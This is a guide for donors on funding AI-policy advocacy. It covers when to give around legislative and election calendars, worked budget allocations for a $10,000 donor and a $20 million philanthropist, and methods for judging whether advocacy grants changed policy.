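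Small donors can also help advocacy groups that large institutions avoid. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an adviser recommends the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state laws. The Secure AI Project welcomed gifts of any size because a long list of donors shows broad support. Americans for Responsible Innovation needed money less because it had already received large grants. This advice predates most of the money that arrived in 2026, so donors should ask for a current budget. Some groups are closed to small donors. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

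Large donors can start organisations, promise money for several years and pay for their own investigations. One critic of the grantmakers estimated that an experienced analyst could write criteria and run a round of grants for about $50,000. To break even, the analyst would have to double the value of the remaining grants on a $100,000 budget, but improve it by only about a quarter of one per cent on a $20 million budget.

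### How new AI fortunes change a small gift

According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the expected AI fortunes could support about 5,000 organisations like the Institute for Progress, and the money will come faster than anyone can absorb it. Only some of it will go to AI policy.

If a small group expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, a $100,000 gift increases this year's budget by 10 per cent but next year's by only 1 per cent. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the budget, the gift does ten times as much good this year as it would next year. An early gift also gives the group time to hire people who can use the later money well.

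But the new money may not come. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the Anthropic founders' pledges are not binding. *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* warns that announced commitments are not the same as cash paid. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the group's budget stays at $1 million, a dollar given next year is worth on average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of a dollar given now, which makes giving now about 1.8 times as good.

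If the money does arrive, a small donor's gift to a well-known charity will matter less. Hard money will keep more of its value because the law will still cap what each donor can give to a campaign. But if 1,000 newly rich employees each gave $7,000 to the same House candidate, the campaign would have $7 million and little need for more donations.

Anthropic matches some of its employees' charitable gifts by up to three to one, according to Canelakes, so a $1,000 gift can deliver $4,000. Such schemes normally cover only charities, so at that rate a political gift would have to do four times as much good per dollar to be equally effective, even before accounting for tax.

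### When to give

Money for policy work has to arrive well before the decision it is meant to influence.

| Target | When money is most useful |
|---|---|
| An AI bill in the new Congress | Around January 2027, when new members choose their staff and subjects |
| The annual defence bill | By early spring, before committees start writing it |
| A California bill | The autumn before, because members introduce most bills by February |
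| A candidate in a 2028 primary | On launch day, probably in 2027 |
| Staff for the administration that takes office in January 2029 | 2027 at the latest, to allow for a fellowship and a first job |

A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by then die. A group that starts hiring in mid-2027 may not have a team until that Congress is half over. Leicht adds that new groups in Washington need a track record, senior staff whom politicians already trust, and time to test their messages. Donors who are still waiting to sell shares can help by telling potential senior staff now what they would fund.

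Giving early has risks too. Launch-day money attracts endorsements, but it comes before anyone knows whether voters like the candidate. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* advised people in sensitive federal policy jobs to wait until Nancy Pelosi, who then held the seat, announced her retirement. Those who waited lost some of the benefit of an early gift but avoided a public record of opposing a powerful incumbent.

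### An individual with $10,000

The two examples below use made-up but plausible numbers. A salaried donor has $10,000, takes the standard deduction, so that a gift to charity saves almost no tax, and does not want a government job. The donor assumes that:

- an expected House seat costs $16 million in hard money, which is the price in the earlier tied race if hard money is two and a half times as effective as a super PAC's
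- the new member has a 5 per cent chance of making the difference between an AI law passing and failing
- a small advocacy group with a budget of $2 million raises the same law's chance by one percentage point, and its next dollar does half as much as its average dollar
- there is a 40 per cent chance that another donor would fill the group's gap.

| Use of $7,000 | Chance that it makes the law pass |
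|---|---|
| Hard money for candidates | 1 in 46,000 |
| The advocacy group, if nobody else would pay | 1 in 57,000 |
| The advocacy group, with a 40% chance that someone else would pay | 1 in 95,000 |

The donor knows of two promising candidates who may run in 2028. The donor could reasonably keep $7,000 for their launches ($3,500 each, the 2026 limit) and give the other $3,000 to the advocacy group now. If neither candidate has announced by the end of 2027, the group also gets the $7,000.

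The plan depends most on the 5 per cent figure. If it were below 2.4 per cent, the whole budget should go to the group. It could easily be that low even if the donor has judged the candidate correctly. If the main rival would do 60 per cent as much for AI safety as the candidate, as Micah Lasher might, the figure falls to 2 per cent. An evening spent reading the rival's record could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of advertising prices.

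### A philanthropist with $20 million

In this example, a philanthropist can spend $20 million after tax, saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, and has not yet put the money into a foundation. Policy charities are assumed to do as much per dollar as the small advocacy group, with the same 40 per cent chance of crowding out. The charities can absorb gifts that cost this donor $10 million after the tax saving, and the 501(c)(4)s can absorb $6 million. Each dollar above those limits does half as much.

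| Use | Cost to the donor | Rise in the law's chance per $1 million of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard money for 20 candidates | $140,000 | 0.31 points |
| Policy charities | $10 million | 0.23 points |
| Advocacy 501(c)(4)s | $6 million | 0.15 points |
| Reserve for 2028 | $3.86 million | About 0.12 points |

Because of the deduction, the charities receive about $15.4 million. Roughly $3 million of it could train 15 policy fellows at the 2022 price per fellow. The rest could support four specialist groups, ideally including one that conservatives trust, for three years at about $1 million a year each.

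The reserve could go to a super PAC, at 0.125 points per $1 million, or to more policy work, at 0.12. Those numbers are too close to choose between, so the donor might as well wait until the 2028 candidates are known. Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* (2025) that political spending has diminishing returns, which would help the side with less money. Leicht doubts that more money helps much once opponents respond, because they can cancel out a large campaign with a fraction of its budget.

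Crowding out, where a donor's money replaces what someone else would have given, is the assumption most likely to reverse this plan. Super PACs would be a better use of money than the advocacy groups if the chance that someone else would fund those groups rose above 50 per cent, and a better use than the charities if the same chance for them rose above about 68 per cent. Donations from AI fortunes could raise the chances that high in 2027. But the same fortunes could also fund super PACs, and the table leaves out the possibility that someone would replace the donor's money there, so the real thresholds are higher.

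If the $20 million were already in a private foundation, none of it would go to candidates or super PACs, and most of it would go to the policy charities.

### What to write down before giving

People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Before paying, a donor should therefore write down the decision the gift is meant to change, what would probably happen without the gift, and what would make the donor stop funding. The donor should also record two or three predictions with probabilities, such as "70 per cent that a committee adopts the incident-reporting clause by June".

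Open Philanthropy staff have made predictions about their grants for years. *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) scored 743 of these, from all the organisation's causes, and found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events staff thought 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Many of the predictions were about milestones, such as whether a group would hire someone, and a grantmaker can predict these accurately even if the work it funds has no effect.

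No large AI governance funder seems to have published a systematic review of whether its policy grants changed policy. When Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, it credited the Institute for Progress with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but gave no example. The claim may be true, and some victories have to stay private to protect the officials involved, but other donors can't learn from the record without examples.

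### Tracing a law back to a grant

When a law passes, many groups claim credit for it. Bores counted 55 organisations in the coalition for New York's RAISE Act. It would be a mistake to divide the credit equally, at less than 2 per cent each. If the bill needed both a good drafter and a trusted lobbyist, it would have failed if either had been missing, while most of the other 53 organisations might have made no difference to whether it passed.

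Process tracing is a method that political scientists use to find the causes of a single event. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sets out four tests, which differ in how much a pass or a failure proves. Suppose a group says it got a 72-hour reporting rule into a bill:

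| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A staffer calls the group helpful | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The group sent its text before the rule appeared in a draft | Still possible | Almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | An email shows the staffer pasting in the group's text | Very likely true | Still possible |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafting records show every source of the rule | Almost certainly true | Almost certainly false |

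Suppose a donor gives the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, then finds an email that is eight times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance rises to (0.2 × 8) ÷ (0.2 × 8 + 0.8), or about 67 per cent. This estimate covers only where the wording came from, and the legislator might have written a similar rule anyway.

Michael Quinn Patton used a related method in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008) to study a foundation-funded campaign to influence a Supreme Court decision. His team interviewed people inside and outside the campaign, studied the ruling, tried to eliminate other explanations, and concluded that the campaign had contributed significantly. This conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody could check it against the justices' private reasons.

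The best people to ask about a group's influence are those with no reason to flatter it, such as the legislator's former staff, an opposing lobbyist, or rival advocates asked to name whoever mattered most apart from themselves. Claims about influencing elections need the same scepticism. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about data centres helped to shape key races, so a group that advertised on the subject would have to show that its advertising added to the anger that already existed.

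### Why counts and win rates mislead

The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got three offices to accept its edits to draft bills. If this work cost about $2 million, as Green-Lowe's figures suggest, that is roughly $5,000 for each meeting or $670,000 for each office that accepted edits. Neither figure shows whether the money was well spent, because the meetings could have achieved nothing, while a single edit that gives a regulator real power could be worth more than the whole budget. A former staff member admitted that nobody really knows what the group achieved.

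Targets can make counts even less useful. One grantmaker feared that a group judged on meetings would book hundreds with junior staff who had no say over AI. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that applicants need to know what funders expect. Both are right, and a funder could address both concerns by publishing its criteria and letting grantmakers overrule the score if they explain why.

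Whether campaign spending looks successful can depend on when it is judged. In April 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that industry groups had won nearly all their races so far. By November, they had lost the races they spent the most on.

Comparing results with forecasts is fairer than counting wins, but donors rarely have enough data to do it. If forecasts typically miss by 8 points and a $1 million gift moves the margin by half a point, a donor would need about 1,000 independent races to detect the effect with reasonable confidence, which is more than any AI donor will ever have. It makes more sense to check things a campaign controls, such as the prices it paid for advertising, whether it tested its messages in randomised trials, and how early it spent the money.

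In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that funders should judge advocates more than individual campaigns, because politics is too unpredictable for a single result to be strong evidence. They would look at how well a group adapts and whether others in its field respect it. This approach suits long grants, but it can protect well-liked people who achieve little. It therefore works best alongside written predictions.

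### When to stop

Failure to pass a law is weak evidence against a group. A sound plan with a 12 per cent chance of success each year will still fail three years in a row 68 per cent of the time. Earlier steps, such as getting a clause into a serious bill, are more informative. If the donor expected a 60 per cent chance of that each year, the chance of two failures in a row was only 16 per cent, and the donor should find out what went wrong.

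A donor should quickly stop funding a group if it misreports its results or if the policy it promotes turns out to be harmful. If a key person leaves, the donor should investigate the group again before deciding whether to withdraw. If a larger funder is willing to take over, the early gift has worked, and the donor can move the money to something that has no other backer.

Funders who stop supporting a group should give it notice and a reason. Green-Lowe complained that funders never told the Center for AI Policy what results they expected for $2 million, and that several rejections gave no usable explanation. Six to twelve months of reduced funding gives staff time to find other work or another donor. Giving a specific reason is awkward for the funder, but it lets the group correct a mistake and lets other donors judge whether they would have made the same decision.
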